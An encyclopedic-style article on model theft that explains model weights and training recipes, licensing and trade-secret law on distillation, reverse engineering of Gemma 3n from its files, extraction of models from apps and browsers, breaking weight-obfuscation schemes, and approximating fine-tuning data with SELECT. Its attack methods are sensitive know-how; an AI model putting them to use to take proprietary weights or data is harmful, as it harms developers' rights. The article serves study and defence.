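# Model theft by reverse engineering released weights and copying short training code

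## The parts of a model and what it means to copy one

Model theft is the taking of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of the know-how needed to build one, without any right to it. The simplest form is breaking into a developer's computers and stealing the file that holds the model. Outsiders can also learn a good deal from what the developer makes available, such as a model released for download or the answers a model gives to paying customers. Some techniques for improving AI systems are short enough for an employee to memorize, in extreme cases only a few lines of code. How much a thief gains by any of these methods depends on what a model consists of and what counts as a copy.

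### Weights, architecture and recipe

A language model is a long calculation that takes in text and predicts what comes next. SmolLM2-135M, a small model from Hugging Face (a company that builds AI models and hosts other people's), is a useful example because its makers have published nearly everything about it. It has about 135 million weights, also called parameters. These are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts repeatedly to improve the predictions. At two bytes each, they take up about 270 megabytes. Leading commercial models are much larger but have the same kinds of parts.

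The weights are useless without the architecture, the design that fixes how to arrange and combine them. SmolLM2-135M is a transformer, as are most current language models. Its software first cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary of 49,152. A table turns each token into a list of 576 numbers, and 30 layers then rework those lists one after another, mixing in information from earlier tokens. A short configuration file on Hugging Face lists the dimensions of the layers, from which anyone can calculate the number of weights. The table has 49,152 × 576, or 28.3 million, and each layer adds 3.54 million, for a total of 134.5 million. The architecture takes far less space to write down than the weights and would fit on an index card.

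After the last layer, the model compares its final list of 576 numbers with every entry in the token table and so arrives at one raw score per token. These 49,152 scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a token whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about 20 times as probable. The example code on Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M-Instruct* page prompts the model for the capital of France, and the model returns a sentence naming Paris. For that sentence, the model scored all 49,152 tokens at every step, and the software picked one. A user who sees only the sentence misses nearly all of those scores, which hold much of what an outsider could learn about the model.

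The training recipe is everything that went into making the weights: the data mixture, the code, the settings and the order of the steps. Nobody needs to know it to run the model. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM2* model card, the 135M model trained on 2 trillion tokens with 64 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) describe the rest of the recipe in *SmolLM2*. They graded the pages of one large web collection for educational quality, removed those with the lowest grade and thinned out the next two grades. They included code and mathematics from the start, whereas they introduced data in stages for a related model with 1.7 billion weights. They set the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, to a peak of 0.003 and let it decay over the last fifth of training. They chose the data mixture by running full-length trial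 trainings, which is slow and costly.

This broad first training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user wants. Developers therefore train it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to get a fine-tuned model. Ben Allal and colleagues used sample conversations, leaving out those too hard for such a small model, and then a set of preferences between better and worse answers. The fine-tuned version follows instructions, but its score on ARC, a test of school science questions, dropped from 43.9 to 37.3. The two versions have the same architecture but different weights.

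### What a release discloses

Developers vary in how much of a model they release. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls a model open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model and see every probability it outputs. The developers of many well-known "open" models release nothing more. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are available under a very permissive licence but without the training data.

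A fully open release adds the data and the training code. Lambert (2026) puts Hugging Face's SmolLM models in this group in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. Olmicro, a suite of five small models from the research institute Ai2, is a more recent example. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated 30 November 2026, offers the training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. By contrast, the developers of models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights private and let customers send queries through an API, an interface to a model that runs on someone else's computers.

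| | API-only | Open-weight | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Claude, GPT | DeepSeek-R1, Qwen | SmolLM2, Olmicro |
| Generated text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logits | At most a few, depending on the provider | All | All |
| Architecture | Little or nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Training code and settings | No | In part, if there is a technical report | Yes |
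| Checkpoints from during training | No | Rarely | Often |

Some releases don't fit neatly into one column. Nvidia's Nemotron models, for instance, come with much of their training data but not all of it, as Lambert notes. An API may also give access to much more than one model. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden instructions, filters, web search and additional models among the things that can sit behind the interface, so anyone who collects the answers is sampling the whole system. The provider can also change that system at any time, whereas a downloaded weight file stays the same. On one test of whether a number is prime, results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

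### What counts as a copy

Security researchers use the term "model extraction" in different ways. RAND's *Model Extraction* uses it to mean training a lookalike on answers collected from the original. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also includes recovering weights, training examples and prompts. A claim that someone has "extracted" a model is therefore hard to judge without knowing what the copy is supposed to have in common with the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out the main possibilities. The paper deals with image classifiers, but its distinctions carry over.

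The strictest standard for a copy is identical weights. Anyone who copies the file meets it. For many kinds of network, someone who has only the model's answers cannot meet it, because different weights can carry out the same calculation. Suppose a single artificial neuron multiplies its input by 2, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and passes it on multiplied by 3. Changing the 2 to 4 and the 3 to 1.5 leaves the output the same for every input. An input of 1, for example, gives 6 in both cases. Reordering a network's units can also change the weights without changing the calculation. Each layer of SmolLM2-135M contains a block of 1,536 internal units, and shuffling them together with their connections would produce a different file that gives the same outputs, apart from rounding differences. Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction a strawman for this reason.

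Functional equivalence requires the copy to give the same output as the original for every possible input, but the weights may differ. Jagielski and colleagues achieved this for small networks with one hidden layer. They also prove that checking whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when the weights of both are known, which means that no known method does it efficiently in the worst case.

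A copy that is not equivalent to the original can still be close to it, and there are two ways to measure how close. Fidelity is the share of inputs, from some chosen collection, on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Task accuracy is the share of questions the copy answers correctly, whatever the original would have answered. Suppose the original answers nine out of ten exam questions correctly. A copy that gets the same nine right and makes the same mistake on the tenth has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that gets all ten right has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy. A copy that gets nine right but misses a different question has 90% accuracy but only 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the original on two questions.

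Which measure matters depends on the thief's goal. A commercial rival wants accuracy and doesn't need to reproduce the original's mistakes. Someone planning to attack the original wants fidelity, because they can search a faithful private copy for weaknesses without alerting anyone.

High fidelity is surprisingly difficult to reach by training, even with all the original data. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained small classifiers on the same labelled clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The resulting models were about 90% accurate and agreed with each other on 93.4% of the test pictures. Fixing both the random starting weights and the order of the data raised agreement only to 93.7%, and the remaining disagreement came from tiny irregularities in how graphics chips calculate. When neither was fixed, agreement fell to 67.1% on pictures altered to fool the classifier and to 60.2% on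 random noise. So a thief with the complete training set could end up with a model that disagrees with the original on about one ordinary picture in fifteen, and far more often on unusual ones. These figures come from one small task, and measuring agreement between language models that write whole paragraphs would first require deciding what counts as the same answer.

A thief may also gain the ability to build the next model, which none of these standards captures and which can be the most valuable part of the theft. Jagielski and colleagues observe that finding the right architecture, training method and settings often costs more than the final training run. SmolLM2-135M has no more weights than its predecessor, yet its fine-tuned version scores 29.9 on an instruction-following test, compared with 17.2 for the older one. Someone who had stolen only the predecessor's weights would soon have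 had an outdated model.

A person can have a perfect copy of a model without this ability, or have the ability without a copy. Someone who downloads DeepSeek-R1 has identical weights, and therefore the same function, full fidelity and equal accuracy. They can run the model and fine-tune it, but cannot repeat the training that made it without working out the missing data and methods. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls released weights "only a shallow snapshot of the model's training process". Someone who has SmolLM2's data and code and enough chips to use them, but no weights, can train a model that should do about as well on tests, though its weights will be different and it will disagree with the original on some inputs. They can then change the data mixture to try to make a better model. An intermediate case is someone who has learned a single algorithmic insight, a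 technique that makes models better or cheaper, but has no copy of anything.

### When copying is theft

Talk of "stealing a model" tends to confuse the technical question of whether someone can copy it with the legal question of whether they may. Anyone with an internet connection can legally make a perfect copy of SmolLM2 within minutes. Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of parameters from its answers, and that technical difficulty doesn't depend on whether the attempt is legal.

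The word "theft" is most useful if it means obtaining something the developer kept secret, such as unreleased weights, data, code or know-how, by improper means. American trade secret law provides a workable list of improper means. The list in the U.S. Code (2021) includes ordinary theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and it expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. Under this definition, a burglar who takes an unreleased weight file commits theft, and so does an insider who sells one.

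A licensed download satisfies neither. SmolLM2 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, modify, sell and redistribute it as long as they keep the notice. Studying the file to learn more than the developer meant to disclose is generally allowed too. The European Union's trade secrets directive treats as lawful the "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a publicly available product.

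The case is slightly less clear when the downloader breaks the licence. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, requires companies that sell access to it to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. A hosting company that kept selling access past that point without an agreement would be breaking its contract and might owe a lot of money. It would still have obtained nothing secret, so this is not theft. Lambert lists a number of such conditions and points out that many have never come before a court. A ban on reverse engineering would be a harder case, because when a product is merely in someone's lawful possession, the directive protects studying it only if no valid duty restricts that study.

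The most contested case is training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, when the provider's terms of service forbid it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds the possible legal grounds for calling this theft weak. Copyright does not fit, because distillation copies no code and the answers have no human author. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion on copyright. Patent law also fits poorly, and the big AI companies have not claimed infringement. Trade secret law requires a secret, and anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. Only the breach of the terms remains, and calling every such breach theft would leave the word without a limit.

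Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a serious opposing theory, in which the secret is everything the model has learned, at a cost of billions of dollars, and the owner offers it only through controlled access. On this view, distillation is more like extracting something that was never for sale than like taking apart a product one has bought. *Compulife Software v. Newman* gives the theory some support. In that case, a US appeals court let a trade secret claim go ahead over the mass scraping of online life insurance quotes, where the defendant had allegedly gathered enough of a private database to become a competitive threat. Sokhansanj replies that the case concerned a database and allegations of copied code, neither of which is at issue in distillation. That is a real difference, but the case does suggest that the amount taken can matter even when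 anyone can request each item.

Under the two-part definition, training on ordinary answers is not theft, even if the distiller lied to get the accounts. The lie may well be an improper means, but the answers were not secret. Tricking a provider into revealing something it does withhold, such as a model's full hidden reasoning or its complete token probabilities, would be theft, and Sokhansanj agrees that this would change the legal analysis. Even so, a distiller who trains on ordinary answers has still broken a contract. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* (2021), breaking terms of service is not usually computer fraud, but using false accounts to get around a ban might be.

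When an employee leaves, it can be hard to say which knowledge belongs to the company. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, says that information can be a trade secret even if the employee only memorised it, but the skills and talents a person develops on the job are not trade secrets. An engineer who recites an unpublished training method to a new employer may well be disclosing a trade secret, whereas being good at spotting why a training run is failing is a skill the engineer is free to use. Plenty of useful knowledge falls somewhere in between. Misuse is also hard to prove. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from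 former xAI staff. Even so, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers are seeing more of these suits, partly because AI technology has so little other legal protection.

Independent rediscovery is not theft, however closely the result resembles the original, but rediscovery is seldom fully independent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* notes that once an inventor puts a secret invention to public use, competitors learn that the problem can be solved and may try harder to solve it. Similarly, when an AI company demonstrates a new ability, its rivals learn that the ability is possible.

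## What a downloaded weight file gives directly

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can use it the same day, even without knowing how its developer made it. One example is Gemma 3n, a pair of small models that Google designed for phones and laptops. *Gemma 3n fully available in the open-source ecosystem!* (Hugging Face, 2025), published on the day of the full release, 26 June 2025, includes short pieces of code for running it in several popular programs. The smaller model, E2B, needs only about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory.

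### Using a model without understanding it

Someone with the weight file can change the model as well as run it. The simplest change is compression. Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. In *Gemma 3n preview*, a Hacker News discussion from May 2025, one reader ran a 4-bit version of the smaller model, E2B, on a Pixel 4a, a 2020 phone. It took 11 minutes to answer a question about a photo. Another reader ran the larger model, E4B, on a 2022 phone and got a full answer in 15 seconds.

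Most programmers can also fine-tune a model, and Hugging Face provided a notebook for fine-tuning Gemma 3n on a free Google server. Companies do the same with bigger models. Willison, in *16 posts tagged “gemma”*, describes Ornith-1.0, the first model released by the company DeepReinforce. DeepReinforce started from the weights of Google's Gemma 4 and the Chinese Qwen 3.5 and got the best coding results among open models of similar size. It didn't have to pay for the broad first training, which Google and Qwen's developer had already done.

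People can also combine two models fine-tuned from the same base by averaging their corresponding weights, which sometimes gives a model with some of the skills of both. Hobbyists have made models deeper by duplicating layers, and one Hacker News commenter says this works fine after a little extra training. Users can also shrink Gemma 3n E4B to a working model of any size between E2B and E4B by narrowing its layers and skipping some of them (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3n*).

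Someone with several fine-tuned versions of a model can recover the base model's weights. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, adds a simple correction to each weight matrix, the product of two thin matrices. Models fine-tuned this way from one base therefore share the same underlying weights and differ only in their corrections. *LoREnc* (2026) cites Spectral DeTuning, a method that separates the two and recovers the original weights.

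Running downloaded weights requires code that fits the model. *Sharing a Swift port of Gemma 4 for mlx-swift-lm* describes a developer who wanted to run Gemma 4 in Apple's Swift language and first tried the existing Gemma 3 code with altered settings. The weights would not load because the two designs differ in several places. A separate fault in the software that formats conversations didn't prevent the model from loading but made it write incoherent text. So at least one person has to understand the design well enough to write the code.

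### Reading the design from the file

A weight file is a collection of tensors, which are grids of numbers, each with a name and a shape. In the common safetensors format, the file opens with a list of these names and shapes, so a reader can learn a lot about the model before looking at any weights.

Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model from August 2025, is a convenient example. The layer numbers in its tensor names run from 0 to 17, so the model has 18 layers. Its token table has 262,144 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and 640 columns. The number of columns is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token as it passes through the model. There is no separate table for turning the final result into logits, so the token table must also be used for that, as in SmolLM2-135M.

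The number of attention heads can be worked out from the shapes of two tensors. Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and it makes several comparisons in parallel, one per head. The matrix that prepares these comparisons turns 640 numbers into 1,024, which could mean four heads of 256 or eight heads of 128. The tensor that rescales the numbers within each head has 256 entries, so the model has four heads. The matrices that produce the "keys" and "values", which carry the information from earlier tokens, each output only 256 numbers, so all four heads share one set. scturtle's *gemma3 270m*, a short reimplementation of the model, uses the same dimensions.

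Multiplying out the shapes gives the number of weights:

| Part | Shape | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Token table | 262,144 × 640 | 167,772,160 |
| Attention queries, per layer | 640 × 1,024 | 655,360 |
| Keys and values, per layer | 2 × (640 × 256) | 327,680 |
| Attention output, per layer | 1,024 × 640 | 655,360 |
| Feed-forward block, per layer | 3 × (640 × 2,048) | 3,932,160 |
| Rescaling tensors, per layer | 4 × 640 + 2 × 256 | 3,072 |
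| All 18 layers | 18 × 5,573,632 | 100,325,376 |
| Final rescaling tensor | 640 | 640 |
| **Total** | | **268,098,176** |

The "270M" in the name is this total, rounded. More than 60% of the weights are in the token table, an unusually large share that results from the model's small size and large vocabulary.

File sizes are sometimes enough to work out a model's dimensions. The page for one converted copy of a 2026 model, *Gemma 4 E2B*, lists a token table of 402,653,184 bytes and a second table of 2,348,810,240 bytes, both with one byte per weight. Dividing each size by the vocabulary of 262,144 gives 1,536 numbers per token for the first table, which is the model's width, and 8,960 for the second, which is 35 × 256. *Gemma 4* (jianyuh, 2026) confirms that the model has 35 layers and a separate list of 256 numbers for each. A third file, with four bytes per number, is exactly the right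 size for a 1,536 × 8,960 matrix that connects the two. Someone with only the directory listing could have worked out most of this.

Larger models often have expert layers, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many interchangeable blocks, called experts. The file shows how many experts there are, because each has its own matrices and the router needs a score for each, but it doesn't show how many the router picks per token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts plus one that every token uses, and the router picks eight of the 128 for each token. Changing the eight to four would leave every tensor the same shape.

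Several other settings add no weights, so they can't be read from the tensors either. Hugging Face's *Gemma3n* documentation lists some for Gemma 3n: some layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, a formula keeps the logits between −30 and 30, and the first ten layers switch off about 95% of their internal units for any given token. Someone with only the tensors would have to guess such settings and check whether the model still wrote sensible text. This is usually unnecessary because the developer publishes a configuration file with the weights. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, needed little more than that file to describe the largest dense model in the Gemma 4 family, which has 60 layers, a width of 5,376 and a feed-forward size of 21,504. With three feed-forward matrices per layer, as in the 270M model, the feed-forward blocks hold about 20.8 billion of its 30.7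 billion weights.

### The case of Gemma 3n

Gemma 3n shows how much outsiders can work out when a developer releases weights without readable code. Google released a preview on 20 May 2025. *Announcing Gemma 3n preview* (Gonzalez and Shivanna, 2025) named some of the model's features, including "Per-Layer Embeddings" and a nested design called MatFormer, but explained little about how they worked. The files were in a compiled format for Google's own on-device software, and Google promised wider support in the coming weeks in its model card, *gemma 3n E4B it litert preview*. A compiled model still contains the weights, but instead of readable code it has a long sequence of basic operations with few hints about their purpose.

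Hacker News readers worked out what Per-Layer Embeddings were from the dimensions in the weight file. One reader found a table with about 262,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and 256 columns. A commenter correctly concluded that each layer gets its own short embedding of the current token. Before that, one reader had suggested small add-on matrices like those used in fine-tuning, another had thought the term was a clumsy name for MatFormer, and a third had pointed to a paper about something else.

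The mechanism is fairly simple. In E4B, each token has a row of 8,960 numbers, which the model splits into 35 lists of 256, one for each layer. *Gemma 3N E4B*, an operation-by-operation description of the model, gives the input to layer i as

pᵢ = (aᵢ + eᵢ) / √2

where eᵢ is the list from the table and aᵢ is another 256 numbers, which the model calculates from the token's ordinary representation. The table has about 2.35 billion weights, but each token needs only one row of it. A phone can therefore leave the table in slow storage and fetch rows as required. It couldn't do this with the rest of the model, because nearly all of those weights are needed for every token.

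An outside developer, antimatter15, attempted a fuller reconstruction. According to SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n*, a summary of the project, the developer found that the preview file was an ordinary zip archive of compiled components. They used a parser to list the operations, then had the AI models Claude and Gemini interpret them and draft equivalent code in PyTorch, a standard tool for building models. The draft needed more work before it would run. On 26 June, Google published its own explanation and Hugging Face published working code, so it is possible to check the developer's reading:

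| Feature | The developer's reading | The published account |
|---|---|---|
| Per-Layer Embeddings | Token data fetched from storage on demand, halving memory use | The same mechanism, though part of the saving comes from not loading the vision and audio parts |
| LAuReL, an extra shortcut in each layer | Present, and about 16 times cheaper than a full matrix | Present, with a rank of 64 |
| Vision | Probably MobileNetV4 | MobileNet-V5 |
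| Audio | Weights not yet released | A component based on Google's Universal Speech Model |
| AltUp, a cheap way to widen the model | Not among the findings SourcePulse lists | Present, with four parallel versions of each token's representation |

The developer was exactly right about LAuReL, which Google's May announcement had not mentioned. The settings for E4B in Google DeepMind's own library, *Gemma3n E4B*, also give a rank of 64. At that rank, two thin matrices of 2,048 × 64 and 64 × 2,048 replace a full 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. Together they have 262,144 weights, a sixteenth of the full matrix's roughly 4.2 million.

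The claim about memory was roughly right. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* states that E2B normally loads over 5 billion weights and that this can be reduced to 1.91 billion, but the reduction comes from skipping the vision and audio weights as well as keeping the per-layer table in storage.

The mistake about vision is understandable. Sanseviero and Ballantyne describe MobileNet-V5 as built on blocks from MobileNet-V4, in a model ten times larger than the biggest V4. Someone who read the operations one by one would have seen V4 blocks, and in May there was no public V5 to compare them with. LAuReL was easier to identify because Google researchers had already published a paper on it. This is probably a general limit on reading a design from a compiled file, because a new part has to be worked out from its arithmetic, which is slower than recognising a familiar one.

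The case is limited evidence because Google wasn't trying to hide anything. It had named the main features and was about to publish the rest, so the developer was at most five weeks ahead of the official code. A company that wanted secrecy could have removed names and scrambled the order of operations. But one person did this in their spare time with the AI models of early 2025, and current models are much better at this kind of work.

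### Models in apps and browsers, and leaked files

Many companies put models they regard as proprietary onto their customers' devices, because a local model works offline and answers quickly. The customer then has the file. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews how attackers extract such models. If the app stores the model unprotected, an attacker can unpack the app and recognise the model by its file type. If the app encrypts the model, the phone still has to decrypt it before use, and an attacker who controls the phone can then copy it from memory. Some researchers have inferred parts of a model's design from the phone's power consumption alone.

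Mobile apps have often protected their models poorly. A 2021 study, cited in *NeuroDeX* (2025), found that 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models, and that 66% of the protected ones were still extractable. A tool called DeMistify got 82.73% of the models it was tried on to run outside their apps. These figures mostly concern small models for tasks such as image recognition, and they may not hold for newer apps. Huang and colleagues stress that extraction is still far from trivial when a developer uses custom encryption or an unusual file format.

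The weights of Google's Gemini Nano, a language model, became public in this way. Google has not released it as an open-weight model, but the Chrome browser runs it locally for features such as scam detection. In 2024 a user found the weights in an early test version of Chrome and posted *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* on Hugging Face. In *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, wave-on-discord posted another copy and reported that it loaded with Google's own free software. Chrome now downloads the file, which takes up about 4 gigabytes, to desktop computers by default, according to Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026). It is hard to call the file secret when Google itself delivers it to so many people, although reposting it may well break the licence.

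In January 2024 an anonymous user posted "miqu", a set of compressed files for a model with about 70 billion weights. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. Mistral had built it by further training Meta's Llama 2, so existing software could run it immediately and nobody had to work out the design. The leak included only the compressed weights, which users converted back to 16 bits. This could not restore the lost precision, but it made the model easy to fine-tune and merge with others.

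Recent research tries to let a device run a model without its owner ever seeing the real weights. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the operating system cannot read. It is too small and slow to run a whole language model, so several groups have proposed a division of labour. The sealed area disguises the weights and hands them to the ordinary graphics chip, which does the heavy multiplication, and then corrects the results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven such schemes are all special cases of one formula:

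W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

W is a real weight matrix and W̃ is the disguised one. S alters a few scattered entries, L adds a pattern simple enough to subtract with little computation, D rescales each column, and Π shuffles the columns.

But corrections must take little compute, and disguises that allow this leave the direction of each column nearly intact. Suppose a column of W is (3, 4) and the disguise doubles it to (6, 8) and moves it to another position. If the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the public model will have a similar column, say (3.1, 3.9). The disguised and public columns have a cosine similarity of 0.9996, meaning they point in almost the same direction, so an attacker can match them. Zhou and colleagues first remove L by comparing at least four disguised versions of the same weights, which schemes that keep changing the disguise provide. They then match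 the columns and fine-tune the result on less than 1% as much data as the original training set. On models of up to 1.5 billion weights, this produced copies with accuracy close to the original's.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) had already broken ArrowCloak, which combines three of the four tricks, a month earlier. Zhou and colleagues propose two more tricks, which mix columns together and also disturb the rows. With these in place, their existing attack did no better on average than one without access to the weights. They tested the new scheme only against that attack and do not claim that it would withstand one designed for it. The attack also needs a public relative of the secret model, so a company that trained its model from scratch and released nothing similar would be better protected.

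### What the file leaves out

A weight file contains the result of training and almost no information about the process. Researchers can sometimes infer part of the training data from the weights, but the file does not list the data or the order in which it was used.

The file also lacks the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments. Common optimisers keep two running averages for every weight during training, and developers normally leave these out of a release. Without them, nobody can continue the original run exactly where it stopped. The learning-rate schedule is missing too, and outsiders know SmolLM2's only because its developers published it.

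Even Google's fairly detailed account of Gemma 3n includes little about how the model was trained. Hugging Face's documentation mentions that the instruction-tuned version went through distillation and reinforcement learning but gives no further detail. Sanseviero and Ballantyne leave the data and distillation methods behind MobileNet-V5 for a later technical report.

A weight file shows the sizes of a model's parts, but not why the developers chose them or how they trained the model. When Google released Gemma 3 270M, a commenter named ankit219 already knew that about 170 million of its weights were in the token table and 100 million in the layers, but had to ask the developers how they had kept such a large table stable during training, how they had arrived at the split, and whether they could share any internal experiments. The Gemma 3n file also shows that LAuReL has a rank of 64, but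 not whether Google tried 32 and 128 first or how much the technique improved the model. A competitor could copy the number in a minute but would still have to run its own trials to find out whether it was worth using in a larger model.

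## What weights reveal about training data and method

Training uses a dataset and a procedure to turn starting weights into final weights. The inverse problem is to recover the data and procedure from the final weights. A rival who could solve it would need only the freely downloadable weights to learn the details of training that developers most often keep secret.

For most models, the training data can't be recovered exactly from the weights, if only because there is too much of it. SmolLM2-135M was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which at two bytes each would fill 4 terabytes, about 15,000 times the size of its weight file, so the weights can't contain most of that text. Fine-tuning data is a more promising target because there is much less of it. Morris, Yin and colleagues point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) that a model with a trillion weights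 takes up 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning examples may take up less than 1 gigabyte.

### Why the difference between two models matters

Many developers release both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, so anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. What remains is the total effect of fine-tuning. Every training example has a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on that example fastest, and training moves the weights a small step the opposite way. In the simplest form of training, adding up the steps gives

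F − B = −η Σₜ gₜ

where F is the fine-tuned weights, B the base weights, η the learning rate and gₜ the gradient on the example at step t. The difference is therefore a sum of pushes, one from each example. Knowing the total doesn't fix the individual pushes, but it does rule out a lot of datasets. Modern optimisers such as Adam rescale the pushes, so for them the equation holds only loosely.

In *The Reference Matters*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the subtraction helps. They took large families of image models, each family fine-tuned from one base, and trained a small network to predict from a single layer's weights which classes of picture were in a model's fine-tuning data. For a family of ResNets, a common type of image model, the predictions were 91.1% accurate with the raw weights and 96.8% after subtracting the base. Subtracting a random matrix of the same overall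 size gave 91.2%, so the gain came from removing the base specifically. Two other families showed smaller gains, and one, DINO, showed none.

The base model doesn't have to be public. When Shin and colleagues replaced it with the average of a family's fine-tuned models, which they adjusted during training, accuracy on the ResNets was 97.3%. They also sorted 2,988 unlabelled models into three families from the weights alone, without a mistake. But the predictor has to learn from hundreds of related models whose training classes the attacker already knows, and it predicts only whether a class was present in a model's training data. They did not test language models.

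### SELECT: finding text that would have the same effect

Morris and colleagues use the difference between the two models to look for training text. With images, an attacker can start from noise and adjust the pixels until the gradients match. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't change gradually, so their method, SELECT, picks from text that already exists. For a model that sorts text into categories, it works as follows:

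1. Collect a pool of public text and have the fine-tuned model label it. If the model sorts news by topic, a Wikipedia passage about a football club would probably get the label "sport".
2. Work out, for each labelled passage, how training on it would push the base model. To save computing, SELECT uses only the gradient of the last layer and compresses it to 4,096 numbers.
3. Pick passages one at a time, so that their combined push points as nearly as possible from the base model to the fine-tuned one.
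4. Train the base model on the chosen passages.

As a formula, the aim is to choose a set S from the pool that maximises

Σ −g(x) · (F − B), summed over the passages x in S

where g(x) is the gradient on passage x and the dot product is large when the push and the weight difference point the same way. (The paper prints this without the minus sign, but training moves against the gradient.) SELECT also repeats the calculation at several points on a straight line between the two models. These replace the checkpoints from during fine-tuning, which developers rarely release.

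Picking passages for their combined effect matters a great deal. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1), and three passages push the weights by (5, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 4). The first two have the highest individual scores, 6 each against 5 for the third. But together they push by (10, 2), which is far from the target direction, whereas the first and third together push by (6, 5), which is very close to it. The formula doesn't capture this, because a sum of separate scores is always largest for the passages that score highest individually, so the advantage must come from judging the direction of the total. When Morris and colleagues simply took the top scorers on a news-sorting task, the resulting model was 48% accurate, worse than with random passages. The top scorers tend to be near-duplicates.

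The main test used GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. AG News has news articles on four topics, DBPedia has factual articles in 14 categories, and IMDB has positive and negative film reviews. SELECT then chose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which contained none of the true training data.

| Accuracy after training on | AG News | DBPedia | IMDB |
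|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages, labelled by the model | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% |
| Passages chosen by SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| The true training data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% |
| Share of the gap closed | 64% | 41% | 33% |

The last row is the improvement over random passages divided by the largest possible improvement. For AG News, that is 14.4 points out of 22.7. The news result is good, but 63.8% on IMDB is poor for a film-review classifier, since random guessing would get 50%. The true datasets were ten times larger, which may explain some of the remaining gap. On the other hand, Morris and colleagues picked the best version of each retrained model using a validation set, which a thief would have to find or make.

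SELECT also did well at ordinary next-word training, measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, random text gave a perplexity of 3.31, SELECT 2.30 and the true data 2.01. For the 1-billion version, though, a much cruder method that chose the text the model predicted best, without using gradients, scored 2.63, almost matching SELECT's 2.61.

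SELECT mostly finds substitutes that have a similar effect to the original data, not the data itself. Morris and colleagues measured how far the chosen text was from the true text in meaning. In the 3-billion Llama test, the distance fell only from 1.331 for random text to 1.329 for SELECT, while in a separate check, swapping in genuine training examples brought it down to 0.685. They explain that the pool and the true data were already very similar, which left little room for improvement (the paper is inconsistent about which of the two was Wikipedia). In the classification tests the distance fell a little more, from 1.11 to 1.07 for AG News. Substitutes may be enough for a commercial rival, but they don't help someone who wants to know what a developer's private dataset contained. When the pool does include true examples, the chosen text gets closer to the original as their share of the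 pool rises.

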